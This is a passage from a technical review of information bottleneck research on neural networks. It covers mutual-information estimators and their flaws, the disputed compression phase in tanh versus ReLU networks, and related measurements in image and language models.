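Binning rounds a layer's activations, which makes nearby values indistinguishable. Saxe and colleagues describe this as roughly equivalent to adding noise of a fixed size. Each layer of the network passes its unrounded activations to the next, so the measurement describes how well the representation would survive rounding or noise that the network does not apply.

This breaks two properties that made mutual information attractive, one of which is the data processing inequality. Suppose one layer computes 0.01X and the next multiplies the result by 100. With bins 1/15 wide, the first layer appears to hold 1 bit about X and the second about 6 bits, as if the second layer had created information. The inequality fails because the second layer receives the first layer's unrounded output.

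Measured this way, I(X;T) also changes when a layer is rescaled, though it should not. Saxe and colleagues consider a linear network that outputs w₂w₁X. Dividing w₁ by c and multiplying w₂ by c leaves the output unchanged. With noise of variance 1 added for the analysis, the hidden layer's information is ½ log₂(1 + (w₁/c)²) bits. (The published formula omits the ½.) If w₁ = 1, this is 3.3 bits for c = 0.1 and 0.007 bits for c = 10. The two networks make identical predictions, so they have the same generalisation gap. A measurement of this kind therefore cannot determine the gap unless something also fixes the scale of the activations.

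The number of bins also affects the measurement. When Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, repeated the standard experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins, the measured information rose with the number of bins. With 30 bins, the label information measured in their ReLU network violated the data processing inequality. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the curves for the tanh network approached the constant 12 bits as the bins shrank.

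In wide layers, even coarse bins can fail to merge inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron for a network trained on MNIST, and almost all of the 10,000 test images still had different patterns at every layer. A small sample can also give a wrong estimate of a larger population's entropy. In a test from *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, estimates from 1,000 samples became inaccurate at about eight binary neurons. As more neurons were added, the estimates levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while the true entropy kept growing.

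### Estimators that assume noise

A kernel density estimator replaces the bins with Gaussian noise, again only for the analysis. If tᵢ is the layer's activity on input i and σ is the size of the noise, Saxe and colleagues' upper estimate, in nats, is

−(1/n) Σᵢ ln[ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖²/2σ²) ].

For n inputs, the estimate is ln n nats when all the activations are far apart compared with the noise level σ, and zero when they coincide. For two inputs, it is 1 bit at a distance of 5σ and 0.3 bits at σ. The estimator therefore measures how well someone could tell the inputs apart through the assumed noise. It avoids arbitrary bin edges, but the user still has to choose σ.

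Nearest-neighbour estimators estimate entropy from the distance between each activation and its closest neighbours. Larger distances mean the activations are more spread out, so the entropy is higher. If the noise is the same for every input, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the noisy activity minus a constant, so Saxe and colleagues looked only at whether the entropy rose or fell. They did not have to choose a noise level, but the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its scale. Doubling every activation in a ten-neuron layer adds 10 bits to the entropy, even though the layer still distinguishes the same inputs.

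Better estimation does not remove the need for these choices. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with linear networks, where they could calculate the mutual information exactly, but only after assuming a noise level. Amjad and Geiger add that estimators are valid only when the true value is finite. When it is infinite, the estimate depends more on the estimator and the dataset than on the network.

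### Networks with real noise or rounding

Another approach is to change the network so that it actually loses information. Goldfeld and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during training and use. I(X;T) is then finite and depends on the weights, and the data processing inequality holds because the noise passes to later layers.

The mutual information I(X;T) between the input X and a layer's activations T can be estimated by passing every input through the noisy network and recording each activation just before the layer adds its own noise. Placing a Gaussian as wide as that noise on each recorded point approximates the layer's overall distribution. Repeating this with many passes of a single input shows the spread that remains when X is known. I(X;T) is the entropy of the overall distribution minus the average entropy for a single input.

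The upper bound on the error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, but grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For one plot in a small network, guaranteeing an error of at most about 0.8 nats would have required 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the results.

Small amounts of noise had little effect on performance. On MNIST, the ordinary network averaged 50 validation errors, as did a network with noise of standard deviation 0.05. The average rose to 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. The noise level can still affect whether compression appears. In a single-neuron example, information rose and then fell when there was little noise, but only rose when there was more. This method measures real information loss, but only in the noisy network, which is at best a close proxy for the deterministic one. Researchers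 still use it, as in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025), which studies networks trained on tampered data.

Lorenzen and colleagues instead round each activation to one of 256 levels (8 bits) during training and pass the rounded value to the next layer. Counting how often each pattern of rounded values occurs over the whole dataset then gives I(X;T) exactly. The calculation resembles binning with 256 bins, but the network itself also loses any information that the rounding removes.

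An exact measurement can still be uninformative. Networks that scored above 95% on MNIST kept nearly all the images distinct even with 8-bit rounding, so the measured information stayed at its maximum in all but the last layer. Lorenzen and colleagues saw changes in the hidden layers only after narrowing one layer to two neurons, which cut the network's accuracy to about 90%.

### Compressing the data before measuring

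Mutual information is hard to estimate in large layers even with noise, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, reduce the number of dimensions first. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but the images vary in only about 12 or 13 independent ways. If an image can be reconstructed perfectly from a short code, replacing the image with its code leaves the mutual information unchanged.

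Butakov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial images of simple shapes, for which the mutual information was known. With 5,000 samples, a nearest-neighbour estimator worked well on the images' short codes, while the classical estimators failed completely on the raw images. For a network trained on MNIST, they reduced both the images and the layers' activity to four dimensions. They also added a little noise after each layer, because the mutual information could otherwise be infinite even with shorter codes.

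A four-dimensional code is too small for perfect reconstruction, and Butakov and colleagues prove that a lossy code can discard any amount of relevant information. Suppose an input has two independent coordinates, where the first varies widely and the second varies slightly, and the layer responds only to the second. The best one-dimensional linear code for reconstructing the input keeps only the first, so the measured information is zero. In general, the method measures information between the main features of the input and those of the layer.

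Neural networks trained to estimate mutual information also depend on simple structure in the data. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) finds that these estimators can be reliable when a few hidden dimensions account for the dependence between the variables, but that no estimator is accurate in every setting.

### Problems with the bottleneck objective

Measurement problems also arise when a developer tries to train a deterministic network by minimising the objective I(X;T) − βI(T;Y). Amjad and Geiger show that with continuous inputs the objective is infinite for almost all weights, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. With a finite dataset, it changes only when the representations of two inputs merge or separate. Small changes to the weights usually do neither, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and SGD cannot use it to improve the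 weights.

The objective also does not measure how easily a decoder can use the representation. If a layer outputs 1 or 2 for one class and 3 or 4 for the other, a single threshold separates the classes. If it instead outputs 1 or 3 for the first class and 2 or 4 for the second, the objective has the same value, but the decoder needs a more complicated rule. Amjad and Geiger give similar examples in which two representations score equally, but one is much more vulnerable to small disturbances of the input. They suggest remedies such as adding noise, making the representation discrete, and making a simple decision rule part of the objective.

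Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, raise objections that would remain even if I(X;T) were finite and easy to measure. These objections apply when each input has exactly one label, as in most training sets, if only because each image appears once. The best trade-off on the information plane then has the same shape as in the eight-input example, rising in a straight line to (H(Y), H(Y)) and then staying flat.

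On the sloping part, the objective equals (1 − β)I(X;T), so the result from that example holds in general. The optimal representation keeps exactly the label information for any β above 1 and discards everything for any β below 1. At β = 1, every point on the slope is equally good. Changing β therefore doesn't produce a gradual range of compression.

Kolchinsky and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST with a noisy two-neuron layer. Varying β gave only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster per digit, or a single cluster for everything. Squaring the compression term, so that the network minimises I(X;T)² − βI(T;Y), puts the optimum at β/2 bits, up to a limit of H(Y). The network then produced intermediate solutions, such as six or three clusters.

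These intermediate solutions are not necessarily useful. A representation that gives the correct label half the time, and otherwise outputs the same blank symbol, lies on the optimal line but captures nothing about which inputs resemble each other. In one MNIST run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs with the same setting grouped the digits differently.

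The last objection is to the idea that early layers keep more label information while later layers lose some in exchange for better compression. If a network classifies every example correctly, its output contains all H(Y) bits about the label on those examples. By the data processing inequality, every earlier layer does too, so the layers can differ only in how much they compress the input.

All three objections hold approximately when labels are nearly deterministic. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment used deliberately noisy labels, so a trade-off between layers was possible there.

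### Using a binned value in a valid bound

A binned value can still support a guarantee if the guarantee accounts for the effect of rounding. Kawaguchi and colleagues show how in Corollary 1, which applies to both their fixed-encoder and learned-encoder theorems. Imagine a second network that rounds the activity of one layer before passing it to the decoder. Its I(X;T|Y) is finite, so the theorems apply to it. Let C be the most that rounding can change the loss on any input. The training loss and the expected loss on new data each change by at most C, so the original network satisfies

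gap ≤ bound for the rounded network + 2C.

Wider bins lower the measured information but raise C, so researchers can't choose bins just to get a convenient answer. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove similar results for kernel density estimates and added noise.

Rounding can add a lot to the error bound at the resolutions that experimenters use. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and can change by up to 10 times the change in one tanh neuron's activity. With 30 bins, rounding to the centre of a bin moves the activity by up to 1/30, so the resulting change in loss, C, can be as large as 0.33, and the 2C term then adds 67 percentage points to the bound. Cutting this to 2 points takes about 1,000 bins. In a wide layer the rounding errors of many neurons combine, so the bins have to be narrower still. Nearly every input may then have its own pattern of binned activity, which brings the measured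 information back towards its maximum.

The corollary also works poorly for the error rate, where the loss on each input is 0 or 1. If rounding changes whether the network classifies even a small fraction of possible inputs correctly, C is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

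## Whether hidden layers compress during training

The 2015 paper only sketched how layers might move across the information plane. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured such paths and reported a long compression phase. Researchers have since found this phase in some networks and not in others. The exact I(X;T) of an ordinary network is uninformative, so a measured fall in I(X;T) can come from the network, the measurement method, or both.

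### The 2017 experiments

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a small network with hidden layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. The hidden neurons were tanh units and the final layer used sigmoids. They trained the network on the twelve-input rotation rule described earlier, in which the input carried about 0.99 bits of information on the label, using SGD with no weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

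"Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information" trained 50 networks, each with different random starting weights and a different random training set containing 85% of the 4,096 input patterns. It measured the information in each layer over all 4,096 patterns, sorting each neuron's output into 30 equal bins. I(T;Y), the information that layer T carries about the label Y, therefore also reflected how well the layer handled inputs the network had not trained on.

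Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby averaged the 50 networks' paths, which were similar. For the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. Their information about the input, I(X;T), then fell slowly for most of the 10,000 epochs. The narrow layers near the output compressed earliest, while the first hidden layer, which is as wide as the input, lost almost no information about it.

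The trained layers also ended up close to the information bottleneck curve. For each of five layers, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the value of β whose optimal encoder best matched the layer's own encoder, and the layer was near the point on the curve for that β. Deeper layers matched lower values of β, which favour stronger compression.

They saw the same two phases on a second artificial task. Their evidence from MNIST, a standard dataset, was indirect because they measured only the gradients there, not mutual information.

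### Gradient noise as the proposed cause

The training loss rewards correct predictions, so I(T;Y) is expected to rise. Nothing in the loss rewards a lower I(X;T), so Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked to the randomness of SGD to explain why it falls. SGD computes each weight update from a different batch of examples, so the updates vary. Early in training, in what they call the *drift* phase, the average update was much larger than the variation between batches. After about 350 epochs, in what they call the *diffusion* phase, the variation was much larger than the average. I(X;T) began to fall at about the same time.

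Their explanation has four steps:

1. Once the training error is small, the updates are mostly noise. The weights wander at random, like a particle in a liquid, but stay where the error is low.
2. Over time, the wandering spreads the weights as widely as the low error allows. In technical terms, their distribution approaches maximum entropy.
3. This also maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains when the layer's activity is known.
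4. H(X) is fixed and I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), so I(X;T) falls.

They used the same idea to explain why depth speeds up training. In simple diffusion, the time needed grows exponentially with the amount of compression, so dividing the compression between layers saves time. If compressing by c units takes eᶜ steps, a single layer needs about 400 steps to compress by six units. Three layers, each compressing by two units, need about 22 steps in total.

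Deeper networks learned faster. A network with one hidden layer still had poor label information after 10,000 epochs, while the output layer of a network with six had all the available label information within 400. This is awkward for the idea that slow compression produces generalisation, because the output already predicted the label as well as possible at about the time the long compression phase usually began.

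Saxe and colleagues argue that the third step does not follow. The distribution of weights describes how the results differ between training runs, whereas H(X|T) measures uncertainty about the input within one trained network. Random weights need not make inputs harder to tell apart. For example, a random square matrix is almost always invertible, so a linear layer that uses one keeps all its inputs distinct.

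### When compression loses label information

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also compared training sets of different sizes, using a network with slightly different layer widths. The fitting phase looked much the same with 5% of the patterns (about 205) as with 85%. In the compression phase, the layers mostly gained label information when the training set was large, but lost a significant amount of it when the set was small.

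They write that this "looks very much like overfitting" and that stopping training early could avoid it. They attribute the overfitting largely to the compression phase, which simplifies the representation but also discards relevant information.

The eight-input example shows how this can happen. Suppose the training set contains only inputs 1 and 3, labelled "low", and inputs 6 and 8, labelled "high". Grouping the inputs into odd and even fits these labels perfectly and compresses the input to 1 bit. The low/high grouping does no better on the training set, but over all eight inputs the odd/even bit carries no information about the label.

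With larger training sets, the middle layers kept more information about the input after training. This agrees with the 2015 argument, in which the best amount of compression decreases as the training set grows.

### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases in the tanh network. They then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and divided the full range of activity during training into 100 equal bins. I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and only the output layer, which still used sigmoids, compressed. Both networks generalised well.

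The difference between tanh and ReLU networks also appeared on a larger task and with estimators that do not use binning. Saxe and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons and used a kernel density estimator. Only the tanh layers compressed, though they trained each type of network just once. A nearest-neighbour estimator showed the same difference on the original, smaller task.

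Two other activation functions helped identify the cause. Softsign levels off at both ends, like tanh, but more gradually, and its layers compressed modestly. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, has no upper limit, and its layers did not compress. Compression therefore appeared when the activation function levelled off at both ends, as the three-neuron model with fixed bins predicts.

That explanation also requires the weights to grow during training. They grew in the networks of Saxe and colleagues, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby report that the weights in theirs increased significantly. Saturation can also explain why training slows in the compression phase, because saturated neurons pass back only small gradients.

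### Training without gradient noise

Saxe and colleagues tested the diffusion explanation by training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which calculates each update from the whole training set and so adds no random noise. The tanh networks compressed about as much as they did with SGD, and the ReLU networks still did not compress. Gradient noise is therefore not needed for the compression phase in the network where Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby first observed it.

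Networks that did not compress also changed from drift to diffusion, including the ReLU network trained on MNIST. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had suggested that seeing this change on MNIST was enough to expect compression there, but the ReLU result contradicts this.

Saxe and colleagues explain the change with a network of three linear neurons. Its weights start small and have to grow, so most examples push them in the same direction. Near the lowest training error, the average push falls to zero by definition, but individual examples still push in different directions, so the variation exceeds the average whatever happens to the information in the layer. In this network, the weights keep growing, so the hidden neuron's measured information about the input cannot fall.

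### Forgetting irrelevant inputs

When part of the input is pure noise, generalising well without discarding something seems hard. Saxe and colleagues tested this on a linear network with 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the correct output. They assumed a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer.

Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while information about the 30 relevant ones rose strongly. Total information about the input, I(X;T), showed no compression phase. The network lost information about the irrelevant inputs while it was learning the relevant ones, rather than in a separate later stage.

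A plot of I(X;T) can therefore hide the compression that matters most for the task, which is the loss of information about irrelevant inputs. If a layer gains 10 bits about relevant inputs and loses 4 bits about independent irrelevant ones, I(X;T) rises by 6 bits. The experiment supports the intuition that networks learn to ignore irrelevant detail, but not the claim that they do so in a second phase marked by a fall in I(X;T).

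### The dispute during peer review

Saxe and colleagues submitted their paper to ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference with public online reviews. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv posted a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and gave an example of a ReLU network that showed both phases.

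Saxe and colleagues responded with further experiments, using the kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimators, and again found no compression in their ReLU layers. In 2019, Noshad and colleagues tested the ReLU example from the reply with a new estimator based on dependency graphs and found both phases.

These results are compatible if some ReLU networks compress and others don't. The counterexample shows that ReLU networks can compress, but not that compression is a general feature of training.

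### Estimators that adapt to the activity

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that fixed bins are unsuitable for ReLU because the largest activation could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If one set of bins covers the whole range, all of a layer's activity at some epochs can fall into the lowest bin. The layer then appears to hold no information early in training, and its information seems to grow as the weights do.

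Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bin edges for every layer and epoch, so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. These bins stretch with the activity, so larger weights alone cannot change the measurement for the ReLU neuron in the three-neuron model. With 30 bins, it would be about 3.3 bits at any weight, whereas fixed bins gave between 0 and 6.8 bits depending on the weight. They also made a kernel density estimator adaptive by scaling its assumed noise to the largest activation in each layer at each epoch.

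They applied both methods to networks with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, trained on the same twelve-input task. In one ReLU network, the fixed kernel estimator showed no compression in the hidden layers, but the adaptive version showed compression in two of them.

The results varied widely with the random starting weights. Some ReLU networks compressed first and then gained information, some only gained information, and others hardly changed. When Chelombiev and colleagues averaged 50 ReLU networks, the rises and falls mostly cancelled out, so the average showed no distinct phases even though some individual networks had compressed. The tanh networks compressed most on average, but networks with some non-saturating activation functions, such as ELU and Swish, also compressed.

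Weight decay produced strong compression late in training, even in the average over ReLU networks, and larger penalties brought the layers closer to a single point on the information plane. Test accuracy kept rising in these networks, while networks without weight decay tended to overfit. However, weight decay changes more than I(X;T), so this does not show that compression prevented the overfitting.

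Chelombiev and colleagues also gave each network a compression score, based on how far I(X;T) had fallen from its peak by the end of training. The scores for the hidden layers did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Compression in the output layer did correlate with accuracy, perhaps because a network's outputs cluster around the possible labels as it becomes confident. Chelombiev and colleagues caution that their networks were small, that they did not derive the estimators rigorously, and that the score was ad hoc.

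### Exact measurement in rounded networks

Lorenzen and colleagues used the 8-bit networks described earlier, for which mutual information can be computed exactly by counting instead of estimated. They trained 50 networks of each type on the twelve-input task for 8,000 epochs.

In the tanh networks, the output layer and the last hidden layer first gained information and then compressed, although the last hidden layer's information also fell briefly during its fitting phase. Measured information in the other hidden layers stayed almost constant and close to the maximum. This is much less compression than in the 2017 plots, where measured information about the input fell a lot in several hidden layers.

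The hidden layers of the ReLU networks showed no compression phase. In the last hidden layer, I(X;T) rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs. These results are averages, so they don't rule out compression in individual ReLU networks like those Chelombiev and colleagues studied.

Lorenzen and colleagues found some compression in ReLU layers on MNIST, but only in the less accurate network, which narrowed from 16 neurons to 8, 4 and then 2 before the output layer. The compression phases were small and appeared after about 1,500 epochs.

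When activations were rounded more coarsely, to 4 bits each, the paths of more layers became visible and resembled the original ones from binning, but the networks fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues take this as a sign that binned estimates leave out information the network needs.

They find the compression phase in a tanh layer even when the measurement is exact, and conclude that the original phase was not purely a measurement error. They also confirm the main criticism, that some networks do not show the phase, and say they could not resolve the controversy.

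### Reports from other networks

Lorenzen and colleagues list six studies that had by then observed compression, six that had not and nine with mixed results. One of the six that found none was by Shwartz-Ziv himself, with Alexander Alemi, and used infinitely wide networks. Goldfeld and colleagues, whose results were mixed, ran experiments with real noise in the network and linked compression to the clustering of representations.

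*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) describes two further studies that reported compression. Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress when the input contains both relevant and irrelevant information. In 2023, Wickstrøm and colleagues used a kernel-based estimator that can handle large layers and reported fitting and compression phases in VGG16, a 16-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10.

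De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) also propose a rapid fitting phase followed by slower compression. They connect this pattern to *grokking*, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, and to *double descent*, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. The three phenomena occurred on similar timescales in two rather different settings. This result differs from that for the six-layer network of 2017, whose output had all the available label information within 400 epochs. A shared timescale is weak evidence of a causal link, since many properties of a network change during training.

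### How much of its input each layer preserves

Spiridonov and colleagues measured *recoverability*, a more limited quantity than mutual information, in large convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every patch of an image. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches entering the layer from the layer's output. Recoverability is the share of the variance in new patches that this decoder reconstructs, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average patch.

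This measure avoids some of the problems with I(X;T). It is finite without added noise or bins, and multiplying a layer's output by a constant does not change it, because the decoder can undo the scaling. But it measures only what a linear decoder can recover, and it gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most.

Spiridonov and colleagues examined nine networks trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, recoverability fell from close to 1 in the first layer with filters larger than one pixel to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. In MobileNetV2, it fell only to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 in the second-last of these layers to 0.79 in the last.

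Much of this pattern comes from the shape of the network and the variety of its inputs. A layer preserves less when its input varies in many more directions than it has output channels. For example, four layers of the same size in ResNet50 had recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The second was highest because its input varied in about half as many directions as the others' inputs.

To isolate the effect of training, they replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random weights and kept the layer's input the same. They did this in 13 networks, including four trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Averaged over layers, the trained weights preserved less of the input than random weights in 10 of the 13 networks. The difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. In five networks, the difference was 0.01 or less in size, about as much as the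 choice of decoder can change it.

The averages are small partly because opposing effects cancel. A weight matrix has a set of preferred directions and amplifies each with a particular strength. Giving random weights the trained directions raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Giving them the trained strengths lowered it in all 13, as did copying how often each trained neuron was active. In ResNet50, these three changes were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the total effect of training was −0.003.

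Training therefore did not make individual layers discard much more of their input in most of these networks, at least as measured by a linear decoder. But the study compares trained layers with random ones and doesn't track networks during training, so it can't detect a compression phase. It also measures each layer against its own input instead of the original image, so it could miss small losses that add up over many layers.

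### Measurements in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They studied OLMo2, a family of models whose developers published saved versions from throughout training. Ordinary binning needs too much memory for models of this size, so they used a softer method:

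1. Scale each vector of activations to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Compare it with a set of random reference directions and divide it between them, giving more weight to the closest.
3. Average the results over all the tokens in 10,000 text samples and calculate the entropy.
4. Calculate the entropy for each token separately, for example for every occurrence of "the". Subtract the average of these values from the overall entropy.

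The result, averaged over layers, estimates how much information the activations contain about the current token. Scaling the vectors removes the effect of larger activations, but researchers still have to choose how sharply to divide each vector between the reference directions.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the upcoming text rose first. Information about the current token then fell, at about the time the loss began to level off. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase but did not achieve lasting compression.

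Conklin and colleagues measured information about the current token, or about the last two, three or four tokens, because longer sequences recur too rarely. A fall in this measure is not quite input compression in the sense of I(X;T), because the full input to a language model is all the preceding text, up to 512 tokens in these tests. If a layer stops recording the current word and starts recording the word ten places earlier, its measured information falls, even if it holds as many bits about the whole text as before.

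The two phases appeared for all four lengths, so the fall was not limited to information about the current token. With three or four tokens, however, information about the output, the text to come, also fell, whereas Tishby and Zaslavsky's theory predicts a compression phase in which the network keeps this information. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happened because input and output are both stretches of the same kind of text, which makes it hard to compress one without the other.

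Conklin and colleagues also describe the models as approaching "optimal compression". They measure this as I(T;Y) divided by I(X;T), which is 1 when every measured bit about the input is also a bit about the output. They acknowledge that a ratio of 1 is generally a looser limit than the true information bottleneck curve.

Across 47 published models and six benchmarks, models with less information about the current token tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.38. The ratio correlated more strongly with scores, at 0.52. The strongest correlation, 0.76, was with how much information the activations contained about which of two responses people preferred. The models also differed in size, training data and later fine-tuning, so these correlations do not show that compression improved their performance.

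### The main studies compared

| Study | Network | Estimator | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby | Small tanh networks, twelve-input task | 30 fixed bins | Long compression phase, which lost label information with 5% of the data |
| Saxe and colleagues | Tanh and ReLU networks, twelve-input task and MNIST | Fixed bins, kernel density, nearest neighbours | Compression in tanh layers but not in ReLU hidden layers |
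| Saxe and colleagues | Linear network, 70 of 100 inputs irrelevant | Exact calculation with assumed noise | Total information rose while information about irrelevant inputs fell |
| Chelombiev and colleagues | Small networks with various activation functions, twelve-input task | Adaptive bins and adaptive kernel density | Compression in some ReLU networks, but not on average without weight decay |
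| Lorenzen and colleagues | 8-bit tanh and ReLU networks, twelve-input task | Exact counting | Compression in the last tanh hidden layer and in output layers, but not in ReLU hidden layers |
| Lorenzen and colleagues | 8-bit ReLU network with a two-neuron layer, MNIST | Exact counting | Small compression phases |
| Spiridonov and colleagues | 13 trained image networks | Linear reconstruction of each layer's input | Mostly small differences between trained and random layers; no measurements during training |
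| Conklin and colleagues | OLMo2 language models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Soft entropy estimate for one to four tokens | Compression in the two larger models but not in the smallest |

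## Clustering and low rank as forms of compression

In a deterministic tanh network trained on a finite dataset, the exact I(X;T) stays constant while its binned estimate often falls. Goldfeld and colleagues attribute the fall to clustering. During training, a layer's activations for inputs of the same class move closer together, until the bins no longer separate them. Goldfeld and colleagues established the link between clustering and the fall in networks with real internal noise, where I(X;T) itself can fall.

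### Clusters in noisy networks

Their simplest network is a single tanh neuron with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 on its output. It learns to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. For each input, the noisy output follows a narrow bell curve, and I(X;T) measures how distinguishable the four curves are.

The weight starts at zero, so the curves coincide and T carries no information about X. As the weight grows, the curves separate. If the inputs are equally likely, I(X;T) reaches 2 bits once all four curves are distinct. The three inputs of the first class reach the flat part of tanh one after another, and their curves merge near −1. I(X;T) falls to 1.5 bits when two of them have merged and to 0.81 bits when all three have. Goldfeld and colleagues saw these two drops after about 1,000 and 10,000 epochs.

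The same thing happened in a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network. Information in the fifth layer, which has three neurons, rose until epoch 28 as the activations spread out. From about epoch 80 the activations gathered into clusters, mostly of a single class, and the information fell. Saturation then pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible values, and the information fell further.

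Goldfeld and colleagues also trained this network with a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops most neurons from saturating. The tight clusters disappeared, and so did the compression, apart from small early fluctuations. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. Clusters can also form without saturation. In a purely linear network, information fell as the layers projected the inputs onto fewer dimensions and several clusters formed.

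The link between clustering and information holds only when the noise is small. With twice as much noise, the tanh neurons still saturated and the inputs still clustered, but I(X;T) hardly fell. The noise had already made inputs of the same class hard to tell apart, so tighter clustering removed little further information about them.

### What the bins record

In a deterministic network, the binned estimate of I(X;T) equals the entropy of the binned activity, which is high when the inputs are spread evenly over many bins and low when most of them fall into a few. Goldfeld and colleagues found that in noisy networks this entropy rose and fell with I(X;T), although the values differed. They conclude that the earlier plots of deterministic networks reflected clustering.

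Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, adds a second possibility, that the whole layer shrinks. His example has 512 points in four equal classes. If the bins are wider than each cluster but narrower than the gaps between clusters, each class falls into its own bin and the estimate is 2 bits. If the bins are narrow enough to separate every point, the estimate is 9 bits, and if they are very wide, it is almost 0. Shrinking all the activations has the same effect as widening the bins.

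Geiger calls both clustering and shrinking *geometric compression*, and finds that one or the other can explain most reported compression phases. Chelombiev and colleagues found compression with an adaptive kernel estimator, which rules out simple shrinking and leaves clustering as the explanation. In networks whose activations take only a few values, however, a fall in I(X;T) is a real loss of information.

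Binning can also fail to detect clusters. In the MNIST network where nearly every image kept its own pattern of bins, the last two layers already placed images of the same digit much closer together than images of different digits after one epoch. The binned entropy of most individual neurons in the third layer also fell during training.

### Neural collapse and local rank

*Neural collapse* is an extreme form of clustering that appears late in the training of many classifiers. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes it, the activations of each class converge on their mean, and the class means move as far apart from one another as possible. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, measure the clustering of c classes as

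NC = 1/(c(c − 1)) × Σ (Vᵢ + Vⱼ)/‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes. Here μᵢ is the mean activity for class i, and Vᵢ is the average squared distance of that class's activations from μᵢ. A *low* NC means tight, well-separated clusters. Multiplying all the activations by a constant leaves NC unchanged, so it does not register shrinking.

*Local rank* is the number of independent input directions to which a layer responds, averaged over inputs. Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024) define it in *Learning to Compress* as the average rank of the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activity before the nonlinear function, with respect to the input. A layer that computes only x₁ + x₂ from two pixels has a local rank of 1, because raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount does not change the output. In trained networks, even tiny responses count towards the exact rank,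 so they count only responses stronger than a threshold ε.

### Tight clusters that keep every bit

The eight-input example shows that clustering and information do not always go together. Suppose a single neuron maps the four "low" inputs to equally spaced values around −1 and the four "high" inputs to equally spaced values around 1. The table compares this neuron, at a wide and a narrow spacing, with one that outputs −1 for odd inputs and 1 for even ones. The bins are 0.2 wide, with one centred on zero.

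| Neuron | NC | I(X;T) in bits | Binned estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval 0.4 | 0.05 | 3 | 3 |
| Interval 0.004 | 0.000005 | 3 | 1 |
| Odd and even | infinite | 1 | 1 |

Narrowing the interval makes the clusters 100 times tighter, but each input still has its own value, so someone who reads T precisely can recover the input, and only the binned estimate falls. The odd/even neuron does discard 2 bits, but it gives the two classes the same mean, so they do not form separate clusters.

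Low rank doesn't imply a loss of information either. If the input is a pair of digits, a and b, a neuron that computes 10a + b has a local rank of 1 instead of 2. Its output is still different for each of the 100 pairs, so it keeps all 6.6 bits.

### Clustering with a fixed amount of noise

Adding noise of a fixed size restores a connection. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, first rescale the activations so that the largest has length 1. They then prove that

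I(X;T|Y) ≤ V/(2σ²) nats,

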